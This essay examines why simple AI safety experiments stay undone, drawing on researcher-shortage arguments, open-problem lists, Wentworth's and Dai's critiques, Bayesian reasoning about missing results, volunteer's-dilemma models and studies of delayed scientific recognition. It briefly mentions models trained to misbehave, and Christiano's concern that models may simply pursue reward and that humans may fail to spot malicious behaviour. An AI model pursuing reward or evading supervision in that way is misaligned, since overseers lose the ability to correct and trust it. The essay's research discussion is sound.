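A shortage of researchers can delay experiments for a very long time, even if nobody wrongly assumes they have been done. Suppose 30 people could run any of 600 good experiments, and each completes two a year, chosen at random. The expected wait for any one experiment is then about ten years, even if all 30 know exactly which experiments are undone.

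Researchers don't choose at random. If these 30 people picked the best experiments first, the 540 left after a year would still be worth running, but less valuable than the 60 they had finished. A shortage of people can therefore explain why good experiments wait, but not why the best ones wait while people run worse ones, which is the more serious accusation against the field.

Some researchers publish ideas they don't have time to pursue. In mid-2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finished several projects and listed many ideas for new ones. It published the list because it couldn't pursue every idea that excited it. The 2026 post *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen elsewhere* collects ten months of one person's ideas, most of which the author doesn't plan to pursue because there are too many.

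Such lists are good evidence that people can know about undone work and leave it undone. They are weaker evidence that the work is valuable, since people keep their favourite ideas for themselves and writing an idea down takes almost no effort. The 2026 post also says that others may be better placed to carry out many of the ideas, so more people would help only if they had the right skills.

### What became of 200 open problems

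The best-known older list is Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in December 2022 for anyone to take up. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. Some of the problems concern very small language models, or networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Others involve searching real language models for circuits, which are parts of a network that together do an identifiable job.

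Nanda wanted newcomers to try the open problems on the list. In a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, he called the event partly an advertisement for the list and said there was "just a lot of stuff you can mess around with" in the field.

A public table tracked which of the 200 problems had existing work. On 20 July 2023, about seven months after the list appeared, the table showed work on 12 of them (6%), according to *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a page on a play-money prediction market. Traders forecast that this would rise to 23%, or about 46 problems, by the start of 2025. A problem counted as "solved" once the table listed any work on it.

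Actual uptake could have been higher, because the table listed only work that somebody had entered. One person in the field had the impression that people very often took projects from Nanda's list, but mainly to build their skills. A student who attempts a problem as an exercise may never report the result, so the problem still looks untouched to everyone else.

Publishing the list was close to the test of announcing that an experiment is undone and seeing whether anyone runs it. Its readers knew that an expert considered these problems open, so a belief that they were finished can't explain why readers left them alone. Seven months is a short trial, though, since many of the intended readers first had to learn the subject. The count also doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of people or a lack of interest. Someone who thinks undone experiments are mostly not worth doing could reasonably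 say that newcomers read the list and were right to skip the problems on it.

Problems can also go out of date before anyone solves them. Nanda's list was more than a year and a half old when Apollo Research published its own ideas. Apollo's team said such lists had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of Nanda's ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. Counting every old problem as work that still needs doing would therefore exaggerate the shortage.

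In 2025 about 30 researchers from 18 organisations wrote a successor, *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, and concluded that the field must solve many problems before it can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. Interpretability had become one of the most popular topics in AI safety by then, but the additional researchers had not shortened the list. Research commonly raises new questions as it answers old ones, so the length of a list is a poor measure of a shortage of researchers. It would be more informative to know how long each problem stays on the list, and whether it leaves because someone solved it or because people lost interest.

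Hardly anyone keeps such records. The 2026 ideas post calls for a regularly updated database of research questions and the progress on each, along with the number of people working on each proposed intervention and roughly how much time they spend on it. The post reports finding partial versions, such as maps of organisations and a list of lists, but nothing that combined questions with live progress. One index of research agendas similarly says that the field has no common knowledge of what people are doing or what they have abandoned and why. Without such records, a researcher who hasn't come across the right list can still easily assume that someone has run her experiment.

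### Searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argued that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to determine whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk man in a well-known joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and his funders keep paying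 him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. The share of the field working on easy problems has risen from 50% to 94%, regardless of which work is more valuable.

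Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. A third character, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Later she justifies this, perhaps by saying that future AI systems will solve the hard part. Wentworth also suspects that the head of an AI company will tend to favour whichever safety expert's views are most compatible with building AI quickly. As a remedy, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

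In the essay, Wentworth mostly assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place and offers an explanation for it, referring readers elsewhere for the arguments that it is. He also concedes that, under his selection model, the easy problems might happen to be the right ones.

Many of his critics start from that concession. One reviewer, writing later, thought that much of what Wentworth criticised was "correct prioritization by tractability". If an easy problem and a hard one matter equally, and a year of work has a 50% chance of solving the first and a 1% chance of solving the second, the easy one is the better choice. Wentworth would presumably answer that they don't matter equally, and that solving any number of easy problems won't help if the hard one remains unsolved. The reviewer also repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because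 of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway.

Another reply compared alignment with the development of language models. Many researchers long looked down on simply making models larger because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out. Someone could have dismissed that work too as easy progress that avoided the real problem of intelligence. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He thought most of it was poor, but that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

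This is a large exception, because more than a quarter of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences are about interpretability. Even by Wentworth's standards, a crowded topic is not necessarily the wrong one to work on.

Some readers accepted that the field neglects the hardest problems but still wanted people to do the easy work. One thought that science graduates from average universities, himself included, could usefully do plenty of it. He considered it a good outcome that Alice moved to governance and Bob made gradual progress on debate. Another reader listed the traits that hard problems require, including not thinking of the field as an efficient market, because people have to believe that more is possible before they will aim for it. If so, assuming the field is efficient may deter people from hard problems more than from simple experiments, because repeating someone's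 two-week experiment wastes far less time than repeating years of work on a hard problem.

### How many people work on superintelligence

Wentworth's complaint partly depends on how many people already work on the hardest problem. Nguyen and Barnett (June 2026) warned in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They wrote the post after talking to someone who had assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was doing so. This is one of the few reported cases of someone wrongly believing that others were already doing the work. But it concerned an enormous unsolved problem, which the person didn't think anyone had solved.

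The only exceptions Nguyen and Barnett listed were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals. They described most other safety work as indirect, including tests of dangerous capabilities, policy, and research on how misalignment arises. After publishing, they called their original title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed the claim. They also said they weren't necessarily criticising this division of labour, and that neither of them worked on alignment.

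Several readers objected to the choice of what to count. They questioned including ARC's ambitious attempt to explain neural networks while leaving out other interpretability research. They also questioned including DeepMind's work on debate, which one reader thought would clearly not work for arbitrarily capable systems. Others named missing organisations.

Paul Christiano, who runs ARC and once led OpenAI's alignment team, probably wrote the thread's longest defence of ordinary empirical work. The evidence is another comment there, which expresses much the same views and quotes his 2016 essay on alignment as the commenter's own. The defence puts the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, which is "fewer than you might think but still far from 'almost nobody.'" Its author expects many lessons from current systems to remain important for more powerful ones, especially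 lessons about how to supervise models and how their behaviour generalises from training. He also suggests that the best way to work on alignment might be to develop model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave. Many simple experiments involve such models, but hardly any of those conference papers study them.

Christiano does not think current methods are enough, however. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He described most alignment research as trying to influence how models generalise, stop them from doing harm, or detect misalignment, and warned that methods of the same type could all fail together. For example, training might produce models that merely pursue whatever gets rewarded, however developers adjust the details, and human supervisors might become unable to recognise malicious behaviour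 even when someone points it out. Many successful experiments on today's models would therefore not provide as many independent safeguards.

He concluded that the safety community undervalues foundational work like ARC's, but that the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding. He thought developers could push existing methods much further than they have, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his. One reader was far more pessimistic and thought no current technique had any chance of working on much more capable systems.

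Even people who do the empirical work agree that the hardest part lies ahead. Jan Leike, a co-author of the Anthropic report on automated research, told Transformer that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. But this doesn't settle whether theoretical work would be more useful. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* questions Christiano's mathematical approach on the grounds that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical.

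The readers of the 2026 post argued over the same question using the history of technology. Food canning preceded the germ theory that explained it by about 50 years, and steam engines preceded thermodynamics by about a century. General relativity is a counterexample, because Einstein derived it largely from theoretical principles. The more important difference is that an inventor whose canned food spoils can try again, while a developer who loses control of a superintelligent system may not be able to. Simple experiments are a good way to learn about superintelligence only if weaker models fail in similar ways first.

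### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai objects to much popular safety work for a different reason. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI system until it seems solved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may release the system without solving it.

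If a company's model has one obvious fault and one that its leaders don't understand, fixing the obvious one removes the only thing delaying the release and leaves less time to deal with the other. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value for preventing a catastrophe, and could even do harm. But he thinks making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. He expects researchers and funders to overlook illegible problems for the same reasons that leaders do. His list of examples, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. He thinks the answers to many other problems may depend on this.

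The argument depends on leaders waiting. One reader doubted that they would, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If companies release systems with known faults, fixing those faults makes the systems safer without hastening their release. The same reader welcomed lists of neglected problems but suspected that many entries would be "neglected for good reason".

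Dai mentions Christiano's counterargument that solving legible problems can be necessary for solving less legible ones. For example, researchers who learn to train today's models on human ratings of their answers may gain knowledge they need to supervise stronger models later. Dai would ask in response whether less legible problems remain that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

His distinction affects which simple experiments are worth running. A small improvement on an honesty benchmark addresses a fault that companies can already see and have commercial reasons to fix. An experiment that reveals an unexpected fault makes a problem legible, as the insecure-code experiment did when it revealed a risk of fine-tuning without offering a fix.

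Dai was astonished that he could still find such a simple and useful argument so late, and took it as a sign of how bad people are at strategic thinking. A reader replied that Buck Shlegeris had made the core of the argument in different words in a 2023 talk. Shlegeris had asked what technical research would improve the plans of an AI company that was already handling alignment as sensibly as it could. An idea may seem to be missing from the field because its author did not recognise an earlier version.

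### What would distinguish these explanations

If a shortage of people is the cause, researchers should be able to name good experiments that nobody is running, and publishing them should not be enough to get most of them done. The lists fit this prediction. If the efficiency assumption were the main obstacle, there should be few such lists, and someone should start work on a problem soon after an expert announces that it is open. The 12 problems with recorded work after seven months are some evidence against this second explanation, although a list can only correct the beliefs of people who read it.

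If a shortage of people is the cause, the lists of undone experiments should also shrink, or at least turn over faster, as more labour becomes available. Safety fellowships are already training many new researchers, and AI agents can now run some experiments themselves. If simple, valuable experiments still go undone for years, the cause was probably not a shortage of people to run them. The field might instead lack experienced people to choose the experiments and check the results, or researchers might not want the answers.

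Wentworth's account predicts that several teams will work on the same manageable problems and publish similar results, while people who try the hard ones leave. The efficiency assumption predicts that easy work will be neglected, because everyone would avoid an obvious experiment in the belief that it was already done. The conference figures show crowding by topic rather than by difficulty. Interpretability is crowded and work on model organisms is not, although the insecure-code experiment shows that such work can be quite simple. Wentworth's selection model doesn't explain why researchers would crowd into one manageable topic and neglect another. Long waiting times for simple experiments would be even harder to explain with this model, since a field that rewards easy work should have done those first.

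## What the lack of a published result should tell a researcher

A researcher who thinks of a simple experiment and finds no report of it has to decide how much that should discourage her. In the Illinois Times, the philosopher Sandy Goldberg described an everyday version of this problem, called the "no news shortcut". If you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But one of Goldberg's friends denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had hardly covered it. The shortcut works only if reporters can see the facts and get them published, and if you would come across their reports.

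*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses probability to explain when a lack of evidence is itself evidence. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came, because tracks are more likely if one did. It is not evidence if you never looked, or if a friend covers up every track. Similarly, if nobody has tried a researcher's idea, even the most thorough literature search can't show whether it works.

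### How much silence should count

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose that *N* researchers could have run an experiment since it became feasible, and each independently did so with probability *a*. Each attempt leads to a public result with probability *s₁* if the idea works and *s₀* if it doesn't.

When the idea works, the chance that a given researcher has produced no public result is 1 − *a·s₁*, so the chance that all *N* are silent is (1 − *a·s₁*)^*N*. When it doesn't work, the chance is (1 − *a·s₀*)^*N*. By Bayes' rule, silence therefore multiplies the odds that the idea works by

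[(1 − *a·s₁*) / (1 − *a·s₀*)]^*N*.

Suppose 200 researchers publish 90% of their successes but only 20% of their failures, since people often leave failures unreported. Before searching the literature, a researcher gives her idea a 30% chance of working, or odds of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43.

| Chance that each researcher tried it | Expected attempts | Chance of silence if it works | Chance of silence if it fails | Chance that it works, given silence |
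|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2.6% | 45% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 41% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 84% | 96% | 27% |

If a researcher finds no published result for an experiment with four expected attempts, she should probably drop the idea, because somebody would almost certainly have reported a success. With 0.2 expected attempts, most likely nobody has tried it, so she learns very little from finding no published result.

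For small *a*, the multiplier is close to *e* raised to the power −*Na*(*s₁* − *s₀*). A large field is therefore a reason for pessimism only if its members try things. The difference between *s₁* and *s₀* matters as much as the number of attempts. If researchers published 60% of their failures, the 2.5% in the first row would rise to about 11%. If they published failures as often as successes, the lack of a published result would mean that probably nobody had tried the idea, but it would not be evidence about whether the idea works. The inference would also be weaker if companies kept successes secret. If only 45% of successes became public for this reason, the chance would be about 13%.

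The longer an experiment also goes without a published result, the less likely it is to succeed. If each researcher has a 0.1% chance of trying it each year, the chance of success is 27% after one year without a published result and about 10% after ten.

Silence is a worse sign if researchers can recognise good ideas, because they are then more likely to try an experiment that would work. But this makes little difference when attempts are rare. Suppose each researcher has a 0.1% chance of trying the idea if it would work, and no chance if it would fail. Silence then reduces the chance of success to 26% instead of 27%.

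### How the efficiency assumption undermines itself

Suppose the 2% figure is correct at first, and 190 of the 200 researchers conclude from it that obvious ideas without published results aren't worth trying. The other ten carry on as before. The average chance of a researcher trying an experiment falls to 0.1%, and an idea that nobody has reported is back to a 27% chance of working. The 190 researchers made their rule wrong by adopting it. They may not notice, because they couldn't see unreported failures before either.

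A similar problem arises in financial markets. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models traders who can pay for information about an asset's return. Those who pay buy more when the news is good, which raises the price, so other traders can learn the news from the price without paying. If the price revealed everything, each informed trader could stop paying and do just as well. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and it would be worth paying again. So prices can't stay perfectly informative if information costs money. In the model, random changes in supply blur the price just enough for informed traders to earn back what they paid.

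Researchers who rely on the lack of a published result are like the traders who infer the news from the price. The lack of a result is informative only if other people run experiments. In the traders' model, prices are more informative when information is cheaper. If the same holds in research, the lack of a published result should be a worse sign for a one-day experiment than for a six-month one.

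A lack of published results can also lead researchers to abandon good projects they have already started. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms working on a risky line of research that may be a dead end. Either can switch to a safer line that pays less. Each firm sees the other's successes, but not its dead ends or which line it is working on. As time passes without a success by its rival, a firm becomes more pessimistic about the risky line and may abandon it even when it would have paid off. The less productive firm gives up first. A firm may also keep working on a line that its rival has already found to be a dead end. In the model, the firms would avoid both mistakes if they shared what they knew.

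The lack of a published result may not be much more informative in a larger field. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994), each player has some private information about whether an investment is good and reveals it by investing, so everyone has a reason to wait and watch the others. Once there are enough players, adding more only increases the number who wait. If researchers behave this way, doubling their number would not double the number of attempts, and silence from 400 people might be only slightly more informative than silence from 200.

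### Waiting for someone else to do it

A researcher may also know that nobody has done an experiment and still leave it to someone else. Diekmann (1985) described this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Any member of a group can provide a benefit *b* to everyone in it, including herself, at a cost *c* to herself, and one volunteer is enough. Everyone would prefer someone else to volunteer, but if nobody does, they all get nothing.

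Suppose that each of *N* people volunteers with the same probability *p*. A volunteer receives *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who holds back receives *b* if at least one of the others volunteers, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, since otherwise everyone would make the better one. This gives (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) = *c/b*, so the chance that nobody volunteers is

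(1 − *p*)^*N* = (*c/b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If each researcher values the result at ten times the effort of getting it, *c/b* is 0.1. With two researchers, each has a 90% chance of volunteering, and there is a 1% chance that neither does. With ten, each has a 23% chance of volunteering, and there is a 7.7% chance that nobody does. With a hundred, these figures are 2.3% and 9.8%. However large the group, the chance that nobody volunteers stays below 10%, so waiting for others can't by itself explain why many easy, valuable experiments remain undone.

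*Let George Do It* quotes a more pessimistic claim that the economist Mancur Olson made in 1965, that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members need. The theory also predicts that larger groups do worse, but experiments have found people more willing to volunteer than it predicts. In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), 648 people played the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. In the groups of about 100, the theory predicted that fewer than 1% would volunteer, but about 20% did. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, but a third of the groups of three had none at the lower cost, and more than half had none at the higher cost. The problem in large groups was duplication, as about 20 people paid when only one needed to.

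Only four of these groups had more than 15 members, and everyone knew exactly what to do and how many others could do it. Players also could not delay their decision. In an earlier experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% succeeded, but about two-thirds of those groups did so only in the last moments. Research has no such deadline, so people who would eventually volunteer may still leave an experiment undone for a long time.

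Diekmann linked the dilemma to "diffusion of responsibility", a term from a 1968 study by the psychologists Darley and Latané. They found that each participant was less likely to report an emergency if more bystanders were present. But each group had only one real participant, and the others were the experimenters' assistants, so the study couldn't show whether a victim is less likely to get help when the group is larger.

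Unlike a volunteer in the game, a researcher may do the work and fail. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, models voters who search for a fact and tell their contacts if they find it. Better-connected people can learn from more contacts, but have less reason to search themselves. More connections leave people better informed if a search tends to succeed early or not at all, but worse informed if it tends to succeed only after a lot of effort. If the same were true of research, waiting for others would hold back hard problems more than simple experiments. This is closer to Wentworth's complaint that researchers avoid the hard problems than to the complaint that simple experiments go undone.

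### Adding the belief that someone has done it

In the volunteer's dilemma, the false belief that someone has already run the experiment makes it much more likely that nobody will. Suppose each of a hundred researchers thinks it 80% likely that someone has. Running the experiment would then benefit her only in the remaining 20% of cases, so her expected benefit falls from *b* to 0.2*b* and the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance that nobody acts rises from about 10% to about 50%. If each researcher thinks it at least 90% likely, the expected benefit no longer exceeds the cost, and nobody acts.

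However, the belief that someone has already done an experiment matters much less when the result is worth far more than the effort. If the result is worth a hundred times the effort and researchers are 80% sure the experiment has been done, there is only about a 5% chance that nobody runs it. They would have to be 99% sure before everyone gave up. The efficiency assumption can therefore explain why extremely valuable and easy experiments are left undone only if researchers are almost certain that someone has done them.

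Researchers would also have to avoid checking whether the experiment has been done. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that someone has done a six-week experiment, and expects nobody else to run it if they haven't. The result would be worth sixty weeks of her time if it is new and nothing if it isn't. If she runs the experiment without checking, she gains nothing on average. If a literature search would settle the question, she has a one in ten chance of finding that the experiment is undone and gaining 54 weeks by running it. That averages 5.4 weeks, so it would be worth spending up to about five weeks on the search. A belief that someone published the result should therefore seldom stop a good experiment for long. A belief that someone ran it privately, or that it failed and nobody reported it, is more likely to stop the experiment because she can't easily check.

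In all these calculations, *b* is what the result is worth to the researcher herself. If the result would bring her little credit, *b* may be too small to justify running the experiment, even if she believes nobody else has done it.

### The reward for being first

The volunteer in Diekmann's game ends up worse off than those who waited, but in science the volunteer may end up better off, since colleagues give more credit to whoever publishes first. This reward encourages researchers to hurry instead of waiting.

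*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who can leave their ordinary work to race for the solution to a well-known problem. In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol have abilities of 10, 5 and 4, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to their share of the total ability in the race. The winner receives 20. Entering reduces a scientist's payoff by 4, and the time away from other work reduces it further. If Alice and Bob enter, both gain on average, but Carol would lose on average by joining them. If Alice and Carol enter instead, Bob should stay out.

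Somebody always enters as long as the prize would be worth the effort for someone who entered alone. Alice would enter even if she believed that Bob and Carol already had. A false belief that others are working on the problem could keep Bob or Carol out, but in this example Alice would still work on it. If she believed that someone had already solved it, however, she would stay out, because she would see no prize left to win.

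Other models of competition predict that people do easy work too eagerly. In *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that competition puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns, so firms tackle good problems too soon. These models concern firms competing for profit, so the same would happen in alignment only if simple experiments brought enough credit to be worth racing for.

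Scientists may also overestimate how often others are doing the same work. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked biologists how likely a rival was to beat them to publication after they had submitted a paper. The biologists put the chance at 27%, when it was about 3%. These estimates concerned finished papers, so they don't show that fear of being scooped stops anyone from starting an experiment. Hill and Stein also found that in structural biology, the losing paper in a race still receives 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

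Even when people race, they can leave some ideas untried. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2018) models firms that choose among equally good ideas without knowing what the others have chosen. If there are as many firms as ideas, 37% of the ideas attract no firms and 26% attract two or more. This happens even though no firm in the model has a false belief about what others have done. So if two teams publish the same alignment result in the same month, that is weak evidence that the field has also tried the related experiments.

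### How many people have had the idea

These calculations mostly treat researchers as identical. In practice, two or three people with the right skills and a free month may matter more than the other 200. Differences between people can also make neglect less likely. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that people have some dislike of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty with unknown probabilities. In its model, large groups then contain some members who always volunteer and others who never do, so someone is certain to act.

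The calculation also assumes that researchers choose experiments independently, but they read the same papers and use the same tools. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI tools speed up work in established fields while narrowing the range of questions that researchers ask. Suppose 200 researchers follow fashions so closely that they amount to only 20 independent ones, each with a 2% chance of trying the experiment. The lack of a published result then lowers the chance of success from 30% to 24%. If all 200 were independent, it would fall to 2.5%.

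The assumption that everyone has thought of the experiment is the one most likely to be wrong. The probability *a* is the chance that a researcher has the idea times the chance that she then runs the experiment. If one in a hundred thinks of it, and one in ten of those runs it, *a* is 0.1% and the lack of a published result means little. Many people think of routine variations on a well-known experiment, so the lack of a published result is a worse sign for those than for an unusual idea.

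People may also fail to act on an idea because they overestimate how many others have had it. Suppose three people have thought of an experiment worth ten times the effort of running it, and each assumes that 99 others have thought of it too. If they follow the equilibrium for a hundred people, each runs it with a probability of 2.3%, and there is a 93% chance that nobody does. This can happen even if none of them believes that anyone has already run it. Even if they volunteered as readily as the people in Kopányi-Peuker's largest groups, the experiment would go undone about half the time.

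## Delayed recognition and rediscovery in other sciences

How much weight to give a lack of published work on an idea depends partly on how often researchers overlook something valuable. In older sciences, this can be studied with citation databases, some covering more than a century, which list which papers cite which. They contain many cases of *delayed recognition*, in which researchers ignore a published result for years and then use it widely.

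The standard example of delayed recognition is Gregor Mendel, whose 1865 paper on inheritance in plants supposedly went unnoticed for 34 years. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) describes a 1970 note in which Eugene Garfield, who owned the only citation database of the time, rejected the claim that scientists had failed to acknowledge Mendel's work. Ten years later Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition", and he went on collecting possible cases from readers of his magazine.

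In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, Garfield (1990) eventually defined delayed recognition numerically. A paper qualified if it had ten or fewer citations a year ten years after publication and at least ten times as many after twenty. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in his database met this definition. One was a 1948 paper by the pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist on the receptors through which adrenaline acts. One journal rejected it, and Ahlquist thought another accepted it only because he was friends with a leading physiologist. The paper had about eight citations a year for its first decade and 134 in 1967. He blamed the delay on ideas about adrenaline that dated from 1890 and did not fit his own.

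In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) coined the name *sleeping beauty* for a paper that gets few citations for a long time and then a sudden surge. He varied the length of the sleep, the number of citations allowed during it, and the number required in the four years afterwards. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four.

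With looser criteria, he got 100 to 1,000 sleeping beauties a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all papers. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* puts his rate at about 0.01%, the bottom of that range, and calls his thresholds somewhat arbitrary. In the formula he fitted to his counts, doubling the required length of sleep cuts the number of sleeping beauties to about a sixth, and doubling the citations required afterwards cuts it to about a hundredth.

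### The beauty coefficient

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) gave every paper a score instead of using thresholds. They used 384,649 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society and 22,379,244 from the Web of Science, which covers most fields. Every paper had at least one citation.

Their score, the *beauty coefficient*, compares a paper's citations with a straight line. Let *cₜ* be the number of citations it receives *t* years after publication, and let *m* be the year in which it receives the most. The line runs from the citations in year 0 to the citations in the peak year, so its height in year *t* is

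*ℓₜ* = *c₀* + (*cₘ* − *c₀*)·*t*/*m*.

The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls short of this line in each year, divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none:

*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*), for *t* from 0 to *m*.

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and then 20 citations a year. The line rises by four a year.

| Years after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
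| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Straight line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| Shortfall ÷ max(1, citations) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 30. A paper whose citations grew steadily from 0 to 20 would score 0, and one that gained most of its citations early would score below 0. The awakening year is the year in which the paper is furthest below the line, which here is year 4, just before the jump.

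Scores in both databases ranged from below zero to the thousands without a gap anywhere. Most papers scored low, but no natural boundary separated sleeping beauties from the rest. Some of the highest scores belong to famous work:

| Paper | Published | Awoke | Beauty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
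| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

The 1970 paper that introduced the general form of Markov chain Monte Carlo ranks among the top ten statistics papers for delayed recognition. Papers in prominent journals were also recognized late. Multidisciplinary journals, a category that includes *Nature* and *Science*, had the third-largest share of the top 0.1% of papers by this measure.

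Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citation is a random process, a few neglected papers may become widely cited years later by chance. Ke and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by shuffling the citations among the physics papers while keeping their chronological order. No paper in the shuffled data scored above 30, whereas a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. A model in which papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have also did not produce the highest scores.

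The coefficient combines the length of the sleep with the size of the surge, so a high score does not always mean a long wait. A paper that gets 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and then 200 citations in successive years scores 318, while one that goes uncited for 33 years and then gets 20 citations in a year scores 320. Either would just make the top 1,000 of the 22 million. In a field like AI, where a popular paper can collect hundreds of citations in a year, a sleep of four years could score as high as one of several decades in a field with fewer citations.

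A paper can have few citations even when researchers use its idea. Pearson's 1901 paper is an early source for principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with many variables. Statisticians used the method for decades before 2002, but they could learn it from textbooks and had little reason to cite the paper.

### Why the counts seem to disagree

Glänzel and Garfield (2004) published *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* in the same year that van Raan named sleeping beauties. They followed 450,000 papers from 1980 and looked for any that researchers rarely cited in the first five years but cited heavily in the next fifteen. They counted a paper as heavily cited if it received at least 50 citations, or ten times a figure based on the journal's average. They found 60 such papers, or 1.3 in every 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to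 five years.

Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, by which they meant that strongly delayed papers are the far end of a continuous range. Such papers can still be rare, just as very tall people are rare although no gap in height separates them from everyone else. The frequency estimates hardly conflict, since 1.3 in 10,000 lies inside van Raan's range of 1 to 10. Ke and colleagues followed some papers for more than a century, while Glänzel and Garfield stopped after twenty years and so would have missed all five papers in the table above even if those had appeared in 1980.

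The choice of denominator makes a bigger difference. Most papers never matter much, so delayed successes are bound to be a tiny share of all papers. Garfield's 20 cases among the 750 most-cited papers come to 2.7%, about 200 times the share that he and Glänzel reported. Part of the difference comes from his looser definition. Van Raan would have excluded Ahlquist's paper, which had eight citations a year, because he allowed at most two. Still, the share of important papers that a field recognises late measures its efficiency better than the share of all papers does.

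An ignored paper is unlikely to become well cited later. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) counted about 1,036,000 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year in their first ten years. Only 389 of them, or one in 2,700, averaged at least five a year over the next ten. In engineering and computer science, the rate was one in 3,100. Only 41 of the physics papers reached an average of ten citations a year, and only seven reached twenty. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting".

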